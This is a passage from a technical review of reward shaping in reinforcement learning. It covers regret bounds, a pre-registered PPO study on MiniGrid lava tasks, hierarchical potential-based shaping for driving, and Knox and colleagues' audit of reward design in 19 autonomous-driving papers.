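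Suppose a maze has two branches. The right one is worth 0.5, and the expert estimates the left one at 0.1. If β = 2, the algorithm caps its estimate for the left branch at 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. With high probability, its estimate for the right branch stays at or above the true value of 0.5, so the agent never needs to explore the left. If β = 10, the cap is 1, and the agent may have to explore the left branch thoroughly before ruling it out. But the cap must be at least as high as the branch's true value. If the left branch were really worth 0.8, a cap of 0.2 would make the agent miss the best route. Gupta and colleagues describe a way to find a suitable β during training.

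Their result concerns regret, the total return the agent loses over T episodes compared with following an optimal policy from the start. In simplified form, the regret is at most on the order of

B log T + (the regret bound of UCBVI on the remaining states).

The remaining states are those that the expert's estimate can't rule out. B depends on the environment and the estimate but not on T. The second term grows with √T, so the number of remaining states matters most in a long run. In the paper's example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze, and a good estimate rules out half of the maze.

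However, Gupta and colleagues build the estimate into an algorithm rather than adding it to the reward. The algorithm is for small environments and tracks how often it has tried each action. Their theorem doesn't show that a neural-network agent would save as much if it received the same estimate in the form of a potential.

### A pre-registered test with PPO

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potentials with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method. They specified their comparisons and statistical tests before the 160 training runs, except those for a later follow-up experiment. They cite Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan's work on the effective horizon (2023) as earlier evidence that the effect of shaping depends on the task's structure.

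The experiments used two MiniGrid tasks on a 9 × 9 grid. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one gap separates the agent from the goal. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. Each episode has a new map and lasts at most 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around it.

The researchers compared two potentials, both calculated from the full map:

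- a straight-line potential, −d/D, where d is the direct distance to the goal;
- a shortest-path potential, −b/B, where b is the length of the shortest route around walls and lava.

D and B are the starting distances, so both potentials rise from −1 towards 0. The researchers followed the terminal rule and kept the last state's usual potential when time ran out. They did ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination of task, view and reward. The table gives the average success rate over training, in percent.

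| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line | Shortest-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 56 | 45 | 84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 44 | 45 | 79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 94 | 82 | 65 |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential was significantly better than the straight-line potential with both views. It was also significantly better than unshaped training, though only barely with the wider view (p = 0.0499, compared with p = 0.007 for the narrower view). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference.

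The reason seems to be exploration. After about 100,000 steps, the unshaped agents rarely died but often ran out of time, and in 88% of those timeouts the agent had not crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential leads the agent through the gap, while the straight-line potential can lead it to a place where it can't cross.

On SimpleCrossing, unshaped agents already learned well, so shaping had little room to help. With the narrower view, the straight-line potential significantly slowed learning (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential had an even lower average, but its runs varied so much that the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.22).

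The researchers also gave agents a progress bonus equal to any increase in the straight-line potential. None of these 20 runs learned either task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and can earn a discounted total of about

0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0,

while the goal itself is worth less than 1. Over a full episode, this loop would collect at most about 6.4 before discounting. The agents actually collected 11.0 to 11.5, so they must have found better loops, probably wider ones with fewer turns.

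The researchers also expected shaping to help more when the agent sees less. They measured how many steps successful agents took from the crossing to the goal, and found that the benefit of shaping didn't differ detectably between the two views. The confidence intervals were wide, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate difference.

### Why shaping increased early deaths

Shaping increased deaths on LavaCrossing early in training. The table gives the percentage of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

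| View | No shaping | Straight-line | Shortest-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 22.5 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 18.7 | 58.2 | 43.0 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had derived this effect from the rule that a terminal state has a potential of zero. Both potentials are otherwise negative, so stepping into lava earns −Φ(s), a positive reward. When the agent is halfway to the goal by the straight-line measure, stepping into lava earns 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

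Dying gives a lower total return than reaching the goal. From that point on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.5 in both cases, and only the goal also gives a task reward. But an agent that dies receives the 0.5 at once instead of in small amounts over many steps. An agent that hasn't yet learned to reach the goal can easily mistake this immediate reward for an advantage. The straight-line potential may have caused more deaths because it also draws agents up to the lava in places where there is no gap.

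The researchers tried to discourage this by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in every cell next to lava. The change made no detectable difference to learning, and the early death rate was 56.3%. The telescoping sum may explain why. The agent loses about 0.118 in shaping reward when it enters such a cell, but it regains that amount if it steps into the lava, which raises the potential to zero. The penalty also applies at the gap, which the agent has to pass through.

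A positive potential such as 1 − d/D would reverse the sign of the shaping reward, so stepping into lava from the halfway point would bring a penalty of 0.5. However, the step into the goal would also bring a penalty, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a shifted potential only on the task without lava.

### The loops that a shift didn't cure

With the 5 × 5 view on SimpleCrossing, three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned. In almost every episode, their agents looped until time ran out. In the other seven runs, the final agents succeeded at least 94% of the time.

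Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the discount factor. They split the shaping reward into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part rewards progress. The second depends only on the state the agent enters and is positive when the potential is negative. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.01 × b/B per step, so the agent receives a small reward even for turning on the spot or bumping into a wall, and the reward is larger further from the goal. An agent that stays at the starting distance for a full 324 steps collects 3.24 from this second part, compared with about 0.1 in a successful 20-step episode.

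In the three failed runs, the total undiscounted reward was 2.51 to 2.77 for an episode that ran out of time and 2.11 to 2.14 for one that reached the goal. With discounting, the shaping return is almost the same for all episodes, apart from a small remainder when time runs out. But PPO estimates advantages over shorter stretches, and the training program also rescaled the rewards by their observed spread.

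To test this explanation, the researchers ran ten more agents with the potential 1 − b/B. The shift adds a small penalty for standing still, but it also makes the shaping reward for the final step −(1 − 1/B), which is about −0.92 because the shortest route has 12 steps. Reaching the goal after 20 steps gives a task reward of about 0.94, so the net reward for the final step is only about 0.03.

Two of the ten shifted runs never learned, while all of the unshaped runs did. The per-step effect had changed sign as intended. In the eight shifted runs that learned, episodes that timed out received −0.61 to −0.85 in undiscounted shaping, and successful episodes received −0.10 to −0.16. Yet the final agents looped in 47% of test episodes when they always took their most likely action, about as often as with the original potential (41%). Their average success rate over training was also 32 percentage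 points below that of unshaped agents.

The per-step term alone therefore doesn't explain the loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes, both untested. One is the rescaling of rewards. The other is that PPO's critic, the network that estimates state values, has to learn V(s) − Φ(s) from a narrow view, although Φ depends on the agent's position on the full map. They could test the second by giving the critic the shortest-path distance directly. The study also covers only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, which they didn't tune for each reward.

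### How multi-step estimates cancel a potential

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO reinforce an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the critic expected. An estimate based on n steps is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀).

A potential adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to this estimate because the potentials in between cancel. Φ(s₀) is the same for every action in s₀, so only γⁿΦ(sₙ) can help the agent tell the actions apart.

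A one-step estimate includes the potential of the state the action led to, which is exactly the expert's feedback on that action. A 20-step estimate instead includes the potential of a state 19 actions later. In the earlier car park example, driving 2 metres closer to the space raises the potential by 0.02 and driving 2 metres away lowers it by 0.02. If the car then makes 19 random moves of the same size, the average difference between the two choices remains, but the noise from the later moves is about twice as large. By Laud and DeJong's formula, the agent needs about 26 tries of each action to be 95% sure which is better. If the estimate runs to a terminal state, where the potential is zero, the expert's feedback disappears.

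Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, say they did not use PPO because this cancellation removes the intermediate terms without affecting learning. That is too strong for PPO as people usually run it, because it combines estimates of many lengths. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's settings, each length has 0.95 times the weight of the one before. The next state's potential then has a weight of 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, compared with 0.99 in a one-step estimate, and later states' potentials make up most of the rest. The expert's feedback is weaker and less specific, but the PPO agents on LavaCrossing still benefited from it.

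Shaping also cancels out once the critic has learned V(s) − Φ(s), because the potentials in the critic's estimates offset those in the rewards. The advantage is then the same as without shaping, however many steps of reward it uses. A potential can therefore help only while the critic is still inaccurate, which fits Wiewiora's result that a potential acts like a set of initial value estimates.

### What this means for the choice of algorithm

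Algorithms that learn from one-step targets, such as Q-learning and DQN, use the full potential of the next state in every update. Policy-gradient methods that use the complete return get no guidance from the potential on average. PPO is in between, and a designer can increase the potential's influence by giving more weight to short estimates, but these also depend more on the critic's errors.

Juliani and colleagues chose soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns action values from one-step targets and adds an entropy bonus. They obtained their potentials from recordings of agents that had sensors the new agent lacked. Such data can be misleading because the recorded agents chose their actions using information the new agent can't see. To allow for this, they learned an approximate upper bound on V* by assuming that the actions the recorded agents didn't take could have led to the best outcomes.

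They tested 18 versions of simulated robot tasks, mostly with five runs each, and divided each method's best score by that of unshaped SAC. The median ratio was 1.09 with their potentials and 0.85 with potentials from CQL, a standard method that ignores the missing information. On one version of Hopper, a one-legged robot, the CQL potential reduced the best score from 3,321 to 1,038. Both potentials used the same form of shaping term, so a misleading potential can substantially lower scores within a fixed amount of training, even when the algorithm makes full use of it.

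The new potentials also had mixed results. On Hopper without the thigh-angle sensor, they raised the score from 1,450 to 2,762, but on one version of Ant, a four-legged robot, the score fell from 3,750 to 2,963. Scores varied widely between runs in both cases. These main results are for SAC, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar used only PPO, so we can't tell from these results how much the choice of algorithm matters for the same task and potential.

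## How is expert shaping built and tested for driving?

Designers of driving agents usually write one reward term for each thing a good driver does and add the terms with weights. They rarely write these terms as potentials. An exception is hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS), which ranks the requirements of a driving task and combines them into a single potential. However, its published form doesn't meet all the conditions for policy invariance. Other designs from 2025 and 2026 use plain bonuses and penalties or replace the task reward.

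### What driving experts reward

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, group the usual terms under four objectives:

- Safety is usually a penalty for a collision. A few designs also penalise near misses, a short time to collision or a short gap to the vehicle ahead.
- Progress is a reward for advancing towards the destination.
- Comfort is a reward for smooth driving.
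- Traffic rules mostly enter as terms for keeping to the speed limit and staying in the lane.

These objectives conflict. In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks the road, and a human driver would wait. Suppose the agent loses 0.02 for each step without progress and 1 for a collision. At γ = 0.99, an agent that waits forever loses a discounted total of 0.02/0.01 = 2, so it does better by driving into the obstacle. But if progress counts for too little, the agent may learn to stand still.

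A potential can't fix the first problem, because it lowers the returns for waiting and crashing by the same amount. It may help with the second if standing still is only a local optimum, a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. For example, an agent whose first attempts to drive all end in a crash may learn to stay parked, even though driving well would bring a higher return.

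Most designers set the weights using expert knowledge. Abouelazm and colleagues object that they then have to readjust them by hand for different scenarios.

### How HPRS ranks the requirements

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, replace hand-set weights with a ranking. They extended the theory and experiments in *HPRS* (2025). In their main example, a small racing car has to complete a lap of a walled track. The expert sorts seven requirements into three classes:

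| Class | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Safety | Never touch a wall |
| Target | Complete one lap |
| Comfort | Stay near the centre of the track, stay above a minimum speed, stay below a maximum speed, steer gently, change the controls smoothly |

Safety ranks above the target, which ranks above comfort. The ranking matters because the requirements can conflict. A car can't follow a tight bend without steering beyond a comfortable angle, so it has to give up some comfort to avoid the wall.

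A task can have several safety and comfort requirements but only one target. The task reward is 1 when the car completes the lap and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the car finishes, hits a wall or runs out of time.

The expert writes each requirement as a condition f(s) ≥ 0, and the program turns it into a score between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Every other requirement scores

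1 − min(0, f(s)) / l,

where l is the most negative value that f can take. The score is 1 while the condition holds and falls in a straight line to 0 at the worst possible violation. For the lap, f is the completed fraction minus 1, so the score is simply the completed fraction.

The program then multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements in higher classes and adds up the results. Let S be the safety score, L the completed fraction of the lap, and C the sum of the five comfort scores. The potential is

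Ψ = S + S × L + S × L × C,

and the shaping reward for a step is Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s). If the car hits a wall, S is 0 and the whole potential disappears. Comfort counts only in proportion to how much of the lap the car has completed.

### One step around the track

In the 2021 experiments, the comfortable speed range was 2.0 to 3.5 m/s and the comfortable steering limit was 0.1 on a scale where 1 is full lock. Suppose the car has completed 40% of a 21.25-metre lap. It is driving at 3.6 m/s with a steering angle of 0.37, and it meets the other three comfort requirements. If its top speed is 4.0 m/s, the two imperfect scores are

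- speed: 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8,
- steering: 1 − 0.27/0.9 = 0.7.

The comfort scores add up to 4.5, so Ψ = 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 3.2. A tenth of a second later, the car has completed 41.7% of the lap. The shaping reward depends on how it drove:

| What the car does | Sum of comfort scores | New potential | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same speed and steering | 4.5 | 3.294 | 0.094 |
| Slows to 3.5 m/s | 4.7 | 3.377 | 0.177 |
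| Steers harder, to 0.73 | 4.1 | 3.127 | −0.073 |
| Hits the wall | – | 0 | −3.2 |

The harder steering lowers the potential more than the progress raises it, but the car regains the comfort points when it straightens out. The drop is also larger for bends later in the lap. Losing 0.4 comfort points lowers the potential by 0.02 when the car has completed 5% of the lap and by 0.38 at 95%, although a passenger would presumably dislike both equally.

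The ranking is therefore not strict, and comfort requirements can outweigh progress for a while, especially if there are many of them. For example, a car that has all five comfort points and gives up two at the 40% mark loses 0.8, and would have to complete another 20% of the lap to make up for this.

### Where the invariance proof falls short

Berducci and colleagues state that an optimal policy for the shaped reward is also optimal for the task reward. They prove this for undiscounted episodes by subtracting Ψ from the Bellman equation, the same method as in Klassen's slides. But they don't set the potential of terminal states to zero, so the shaping rewards add up to Ψ(last state) − Ψ(first state), which the agent can influence through the last state.

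A hit on the wall causes no problem in the single-car task, because the safety score already makes the potential zero there. The other two endings do. Suppose the comfort scores always add up to 4, and compare two cars:

| Car | Task return | Shaped return as published | Shaped return with terminal potentials of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes 75% of laps and crashes in the rest | 0.75 | 4.25 | −0.25 |
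| Always runs out of time after 90% of the lap | 0 | 4.5 | −1 |

The published reward favours the car that never finishes. A designer may well prefer that car because it never crashes, but the task reward doesn't reflect this preference, since it is 0 for both a crash and a timeout. If avoiding crashes matters more than finishing, the task reward should include a penalty for crashing.

The training runs also used a discount factor γ of 0.99, but the shaping term doesn't multiply Ψ(s′) by γ. Suppose a fast lap takes 60 steps with a comfort sum of 2, and a slow lap takes 100 steps with a comfort sum of 4. The potential rises from 1 to 4 on the fast lap and from 1 to 6 on the slow one. If it rises steadily, shaping adds 0.05 per step on both laps, but for 40 more steps on the slow one.

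| Lap | Task return | Shaped return as published | Shaped return with γ and terminal potentials of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.55 | 2.82 | −0.45 |
| Slow | 0.37 | 3.54 | −0.63 |

The published shaping term gives the slower lap a higher return than the faster one. With both corrections, shaping adds −1 to the return of each lap, so the faster lap's return remains 0.18 higher.

A potential should depend only on the state, while gentle steering and smooth control depend on the car's actions. A potential can still account for them because the agent's observations include its last three actions, which a designer can count as part of the state, as with the stages of a reward machine.

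### Comfort requirements changed the driving

If the shaping term were policy-invariant, the comfort requirements couldn't affect which policies are optimal. Berducci and colleagues trained agents with and without them and measured how much of the time the car met each one:

| Requirement | With comfort requirements | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 39% | 33% |
| Above the minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
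| Below the maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Gentle steering | 27% | 8% |
| Smooth control | 70% | 32% |

The agents trained with comfort requirements drove more slowly and smoothly. With discounting, the task reward favours fast laps, so these results fit the calculation above, in which comfort makes a slower lap optimal. They don't prove that comfort changed the optimal policy, because an agent may not reach its optimal policy in the million steps of training, and even a potential that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can affect what an agent has learned by then.

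Berducci and colleagues conclude that adding comfort requirements had a positive effect in every task. Most individual measures did improve, but the car met the minimum speed much less often. In a second driving task, where the car follows another vehicle, it kept within one of the two distance limits more often and the other less often.

The change in behaviour is a success for a designer who wants a comfortable ride. But a designer who also wants policy invariance has to put comfort into the task reward, as with the smoothness bonus in the earlier route example.

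### HPRS compared with other rewards

Berducci and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including lunar landing, walking robots and the two driving tasks. For driving they used SAC, with ten training runs per reward and 50 test episodes per trained agent. They compared HPRS with:

- the hand-written reward that came with each environment;
- TLTL and BHNR, which turn a logical formula for the whole task into a reward by scoring the complete episode (TLTL) or a sliding window of recent states (BHNR);
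- a weighted sum of the individual requirements, with either equal weights or weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort.

The table gives the percentage of episodes without a safety violation and the percentage in which the car also finished the lap. The comfort-weighted figure weights each successful episode by the share of comfort requirements it met.

| Reward | One car: safe | Finished | Comfort-weighted | Following: safe | Finished | Comfort-weighted |
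|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 74 | 74 | 20 | 97 | 97 | 34 |
| TLTL | 38 | 32 | 10 | 94 | 12 | 6 |
| BHNR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum, equal weights | 99 | 69 | 32 | 74 | 73 | 35 |
| Sum, decreasing weights | 96 | 75 | 35 | 82 | 81 | 37 |
| HPRS | 97 | 73 | 33 | 100 | 99 | 46 |

HPRS was clearly best at following another car. With one car, it did no better than the simple weighted sum with decreasing weights. In about 24% of the one-car episodes, agents trained with HPRS stayed safe but didn't finish. The missing terminal rule would encourage this, but slow driving could also explain it.

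The weighted sums did much worse on harder tasks. On the difficult version of a walking task, HPRS agents safely reached the end in 85% of episodes, compared with 29% for the hand-written reward and 3% for either weighted sum. This is good evidence that one fixed set of weights doesn't suit every task. Berducci and colleagues also report that HPRS came within 5% of the best method on every task. This is true of the comfort-weighted figures if 5% means five percentage points, but on the humanoid robot, HPRS agents reached the target in only 74% of episodes, compared with 99% for the hand-written reward.

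The comparison provides limited evidence about potentials for two reasons. The researchers judged every agent by the requirements that define HPRS, but the hand-written rewards may have been designed for slightly different goals. The researchers also didn't compare HPRS with a version that includes γ and the terminal rule. The experiments therefore can't show whether the good results come from the ranking, the dense feedback or the change in the optimal policy.

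### From simulation to a physical car

Berducci and colleagues also ran the trained policies on F1TENTH cars, which are one-tenth the size of a normal car. A laser scanner on each car measured the distance to the walls, and the policy set the speed and steering angle ten times a second. The researchers had scanned the laboratory tracks and imported the scans into the simulator. During training, they varied the strength of the steering and the motor, the top speed and the noise in the speed sensor so that the policy wouldn't depend on one exact setting.

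A physical car using a policy trained with HPRS completed a lap of a narrow 21.25-metre track with several tight turns, one of the two tracks used in training. Another followed a lead car on a 13.5-metre track. The researchers don't report how many attempts or crashes there were, and they didn't test policies trained with the other rewards on the physical cars. The demonstrations show that policies trained with HPRS can work outside the simulator, but not how reliable they are or whether they transfer better than policies trained with other rewards.

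Smooth control probably helped. A policy that keeps jumping between extreme commands can score well in simulation, but a real motor and steering system can't carry out those commands. The comfort requirements more than doubled the share of time that control was smooth.

### A risk penalty inside the reward

Abouelazm and colleagues also arrange driving objectives in a hierarchy, but they use the result as the complete reward and not as a potential. When an episode ends in success, a collision or the car leaving the road, only that outcome counts. A collision at speed v costs

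0.5 + 0.5 × v / v_max

times a weight that they tuned by experiment, so hitting something slowly costs less than hitting it at full speed. At every other step, the agent receives a weighted sum. Progress and risk have a weight of 1, keeping to the centre line and the desired speed have a weight of β, and comfort has a weight of β², where β is below 1. A broken traffic rule costs a further 1.

The new part is the penalty for risk. It is largest when two vehicles are about to touch and shrinks as the gap grows. Along one direction, it has the form

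penalty = [(gap / r)^a + 1]^(−p),

where r is the desired gap and a and p control the shape. With r = 15 metres, a = 2 and p = 3, chosen here for illustration, the penalty is 1 at a gap of zero, 0.51 at 7.5 metres and 0.125 at 15 metres. One version uses fixed desired gaps. Another adjusts them to the speeds and accelerations of both vehicles, based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the smallest safe distance in the worst case.

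The agent loses reward at each step when it is close, and it doesn't regain that reward when the gap grows again. This penalty can therefore change the optimal policy, as intended. Abouelazm and colleagues think a rule that penalizes only collisions sets the wrong task, because it treats a near miss and a wide gap as equally good. A policy-invariant term would defeat their purpose because it would leave that task's optimal policy unchanged.

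Timeouts carry no penalty, which removes one reason to crash instead of waiting. But an agent that has stopped inside the risk zone still receives a penalty at every step, so if the weight on collisions were too small, a slow collision that ends the episode could result in a smaller total penalty than waiting.

At simulated intersections without traffic lights, the new reward lowered collision rates by an average of 21% compared with the baseline rewards. The agents also got further along their routes, so they weren't avoiding collisions simply by standing still.

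### Guidance from a racing line

Racing engineers can calculate a good path around a track before training starts. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the path with the least total squared curvature that keeps the whole car on the track. They then calculate a target speed for each part of the path.

Leng and colleagues use a basic reward that gives 1 for being on the track, −2 for being off it and 1 for completing a lap, plus a bonus for high speed and a penalty for low speed. They add dense rewards for staying close to the line, matching the target speed and pointing in the right direction. They present these as direct rewards for tracking and don't claim that they are potential-based, so they are best read as plain bonuses, which can change the optimal policy. A path with gentle curves allows high speeds but isn't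 always the quickest way around, and an agent that earns enough for following it has no incentive to find a faster one.

Training in two stages reduces this risk. The agent first learns to follow the line steadily, then explores higher speeds. This resembles the fading advice in PIES, but PIES guarantees an optimal policy only because its advice weight reaches zero. Any tracking reward that remains in the second stage can still keep the agent on the line.

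A designer could turn the same line into a potential by setting Φ to minus the estimated time to finish the lap along that line. The shaping would then reward the agent for getting ahead of schedule by any route, and the terminal rule would keep the basic reward's optimal policies unchanged. Nobody has tested this against the direct tracking rewards on these tracks.

Leng and colleagues add expert knowledge in two other ways. They include the racing line in the agent's observations, which doesn't change the reward. They also limit how fast the car may rotate and how far it may slide sideways. The training program turns violations into penalties and adjusts their weight as the agent learns. These constraints are meant to rule out some fast policies. On two simulated tracks, the complete method improved racing performance while keeping the car stable, but that result reflects the combination,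 not the tracking rewards alone.

### Distance to a recorded human drive

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, do without a separate task reward. They replay recorded traffic, put the agent in the place of the human driver and reward it at each step for being where the human was. With δ as the distance between the two positions and κ as the distance the human travelled in the last step, the position reward is

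exp(−α₁ × δ / (κ + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and α₁ sets how quickly the reward falls. A similar formula rewards matching the human's speed, and the total is a weighted average of the two. The episode ends with a fixed penalty if the car leaves the road, touches something or strays too far from the recording.

Dividing by κ makes the position reward fall more slowly with distance from the human's position when the human is moving fast. With α₁ = 1, a car half a metre away earns 0.61 if the human moved 1 metre in the last step and 0.007 if the human moved 10 centimetres. When the human is stationary, the position reward is close to zero unless the car is in almost exactly the same place, so nearly all the guidance comes from the speed term.

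This replaces the task reward, so there is no original optimal policy to preserve. The best possible agent under the new reward copies the human exactly, including any mistakes, whereas the potential described earlier, based on closeness to a demonstration, let the agent outperform its demonstrator. Canevaro and colleagues accept this and describe their method as imitation that uses reinforcement learning only as an optimisation tool.

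They measured the agents separately, with the driving score of nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving. In its reactive version, other vehicles respond to the agent. The researchers trained the same small network in four ways:

| Training method | Score with replayed traffic | Score with reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the human's actions | 53.64 | 32.36 |
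| Learning a reward from the recordings (AIRL) | 51.74 | 58.74 |
| Alternating between copying and rewards for safety | 77.19 | 78.05 |
| Distance to the human's path and speed | 90.38 | 86.51 |

The agent with the distance reward practises recovering from its own errors during training, unlike the agent that copies actions. It also scored 3.2 points higher with reactive traffic than Flow Planner, the best earlier imitation method in the comparison. The two scored almost the same with replayed traffic.

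Canevaro and colleagues left out planners trained mainly on hand-written driving rewards. Their results support the distance reward as a way to imitate people but don't show that it works better than a well-designed task reward with expert shaping.

### Choosing the scale of a progress bonus by trial

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, use a plain bonus but keep the task reward separate. Their system takes camera images and a route instruction and predicts the car's path for the next four seconds as eight positions and headings. One network proposes a path, and two smaller networks correct its positions and headings. The task reward R comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a path for safety, progress and comfort. For the later part of position training, the reward is

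R + λ × G × EP × (2 − EP),

where EP is the progress score, between 0 and 1, and λ is the scale. The gate G is 1 if the path passes all four checks for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort, and 0 if it fails any of them. At λ = 1, a compliant path with a progress score of 0.5 earns a bonus of 0.75, and one with full progress earns 1.

The gate resembles the one in HPRS, since progress adds no bonus unless the path is safe. But here the bonus applies to a whole four-second trajectory and no later term cancels it, so it can change which path is best. Suppose one path passes every check with R = 0.71 and EP = 0.3, and another fails the comfort check with R = 0.83. The second is better under the task reward. At λ = 1, the first gets a bonus of 0.51 and ranks higher. The order changes once λ exceeds 0.12/0.51, or about 0.24.

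Ma and colleagues rescale the learning signal in each batch so that its overall size stays comparable when λ changes. A larger λ therefore gives the bonus more influence relative to the task reward without also making every update larger, which makes a comparison of scales easier to interpret. They score the trained system with the original reward, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Scale λ | Score |
|---|---|
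| 0 | 88.738 |
| 1 | 88.840 |
| 2 | Slightly below the score at 0 |

The pattern is what one would expect if a moderate bonus helps and a large one starts to distort the task.

However, the gain at λ = 1 is only 0.102 points, equivalent to about 12 of the 12,146 test scenes going from the lowest possible score to the highest. Ma and colleagues report a lead of 0.811 points over AutoVLA, another driving model, with a 95% interval from −0.148 to 1.734. Two versions of the same system probably differ less from scene to scene, so their interval would be narrower, but the reported interval also leaves out the variation between training runs. Without repeated runs at each scale, the best of the three values could be best by chance.

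## Does an unchanged optimal policy make a driving agent safe?

An unchanged optimal policy doesn't make a driving agent safe. Policy invariance means only that shaping hasn't changed which policies are best for the task reward. If the task reward makes risky overtaking worthwhile, the optimal policy overtakes with or without the shaping term. Researchers nevertheless call such shaping "safe". Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use the word this way in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and point out that this meaning differs from the everyday sense of avoiding harm to people or property.

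The two senses are easy to mix up. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, lists reward shaping as a safe reinforcement learning method, describes it as penalizing unsafe actions, and cites the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. But the 1999 guarantee covers such a penalty only if the penalty cancels out over a trajectory.

### An audit of 19 driving papers

Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from venues that specialise in driving. They chose ten for closer study and asked the authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

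| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour without a guarantee or a good argument that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from how people would | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would reject | 9 of 9 |
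| Loopholes | The agent learns bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tunes the reward until the agent behaves well | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

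Knox and colleagues identified shaping by looking for terms that reward ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes, instead of outcomes. They then asked whether the designers had used a method with a known guarantee or had argued convincingly that their terms were harmless. A penalty for changing lanes isn't harmless, because it discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. The classification involves judgement, and they counted two further papers as borderline.

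For the preference check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would presumably prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could test gave the crashing car a higher score. One was the reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. That reward adds 1 per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1-kilometre route, the crashing car scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0.

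### How much crash risk is worth taking?

Suppose a manoeuvre earns 1 if it succeeds, a crash costs 50, and waiting earns 0. If the probability of a crash is p, attempting the manoeuvre is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 50 = 1 − 51p.

The manoeuvre's value is positive when p is below 1/51, or just under 2%, so the optimal policy accepts any smaller risk. At a risk of 1%, for example, the manoeuvre is worth 0.49. If the current state has a potential of 3, shaping lowers the manoeuvre's value to −2.51 and the value of waiting to −3, so the agent still goes. An agent that takes 50 such risks on one trip has about a 40% chance of crashing.

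Knox and colleagues used the same reasoning for their risk check. Let G be the undiscounted return of a whole drive. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the probability of success is

(G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash).

One of the audited rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Under the audit's assumptions about how long each drive takes, the returns are 0.8 for a success, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than waiting when the chance of success is above 9.1/10.9, or 83.5%, which means a crash risk below 16.5%. The agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which lowers this limit to about 13%.

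To compare the rewards, they converted each limit into kilometres per collision. The intersection reward breaks even at 0.11 kilometres per collision, and the strictest of the nine, from a paper on driving through crowds, at 1.02. They roughly estimate that a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US drives about 2,000 times that distance per collision. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

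The collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 for the intersection reward to be as strict as the drunk teenager's record. One objection is that an agent trained with such a large penalty would learn to stay parked, because it crashes so often early in training. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The small penalty is then a temporary form of shaping that doesn't affect the optimal policy after it ends. They leave it to others to show that this works in practice.

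They also recommend that designers:

- define the task reward separately from any shaping term and report both returns;
- use a shaping method with a guarantee, or remove the shaping;
- judge trained agents by the task return where possible;
- tune only the shaping term by trial and error, and change the task reward only if they learn something new about what the task requires.

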